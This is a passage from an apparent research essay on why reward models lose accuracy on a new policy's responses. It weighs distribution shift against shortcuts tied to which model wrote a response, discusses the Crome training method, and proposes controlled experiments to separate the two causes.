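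The training data already covers the policy's responses well, even though accuracy collapsed on them as it would under distribution shift. Half of the training responses came from A, so no response is more than twice as likely under the policy as in the training data, and the chi-square coefficient is at most √2 ≈ 1.41.

Tang and colleagues' bound still holds in this case because the other factor, the error on the training distribution, is large. The reward model scores all of A's responses alike, regardless of quality. The preference loss does not reflect this error because no training pair compares two responses from A. Tang and colleagues point out that pairwise labels usually don't reveal the squared error in the bound.

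Real reward models probably also learn a little about quality, as in the two-feature example, so their accuracy would fall only part of the way to 50%.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that when a different model generates the answers, the relation between real quality and reward stays the same, while correlations with superficial features may change. On that assumption, a rule based on real quality still holds with a new generator, but a shortcut may stop working. A new generator can also produce responses unlike any in the training data, and even a reward model without shortcuts may make mistakes on those. Both faults can therefore cause errors when the generator changes, which helps explain why they look alike.

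Crome, a method for training reward models, reduces their use of shortcuts without identifying the shortcuts first. A language model rewrites answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answers the question, so a reward model that still prefers one must be responding to something else, possibly its author's style. Crome raised average accuracy on the original RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. This improvement doesn't show how much authorship contributed to the original errors, because length, formatting and other superficial features could have caused them too. The reward model could also learn to ignore style only when both answers are irrelevant.

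No published study appears to compare reward models trained on single-generator and mixed-generator pairs with everything else held fixed. Such a study could build two datasets from the same responses by models A and B. One would always pair A with B, and the other would pair A with A and B with B. The chi-square coefficient would be the same for both, because it depends on how often each response appears, not on which responses are paired. If the reward model trained on same-model pairs ranked the policy's responses better, coverage of individual responses couldn't be the reason. The experimenter would have to match the quality gaps across the two datasets, though, because two responses from one model are often closer in quality than responses from two models.

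Another test requires less compute because it involves no retraining. A developer could take a reward model trained on pairs of A against B and test it on new pairs in which both responses come from A, both from B or both from the policy, again with similar gaps in quality. If its accuracy is already low on the pairs from A or from B, unfamiliar text isn't the cause, and a provenance cue is a likely one. If its accuracy drops only on the policy's pairs, distribution shift is the better explanation.
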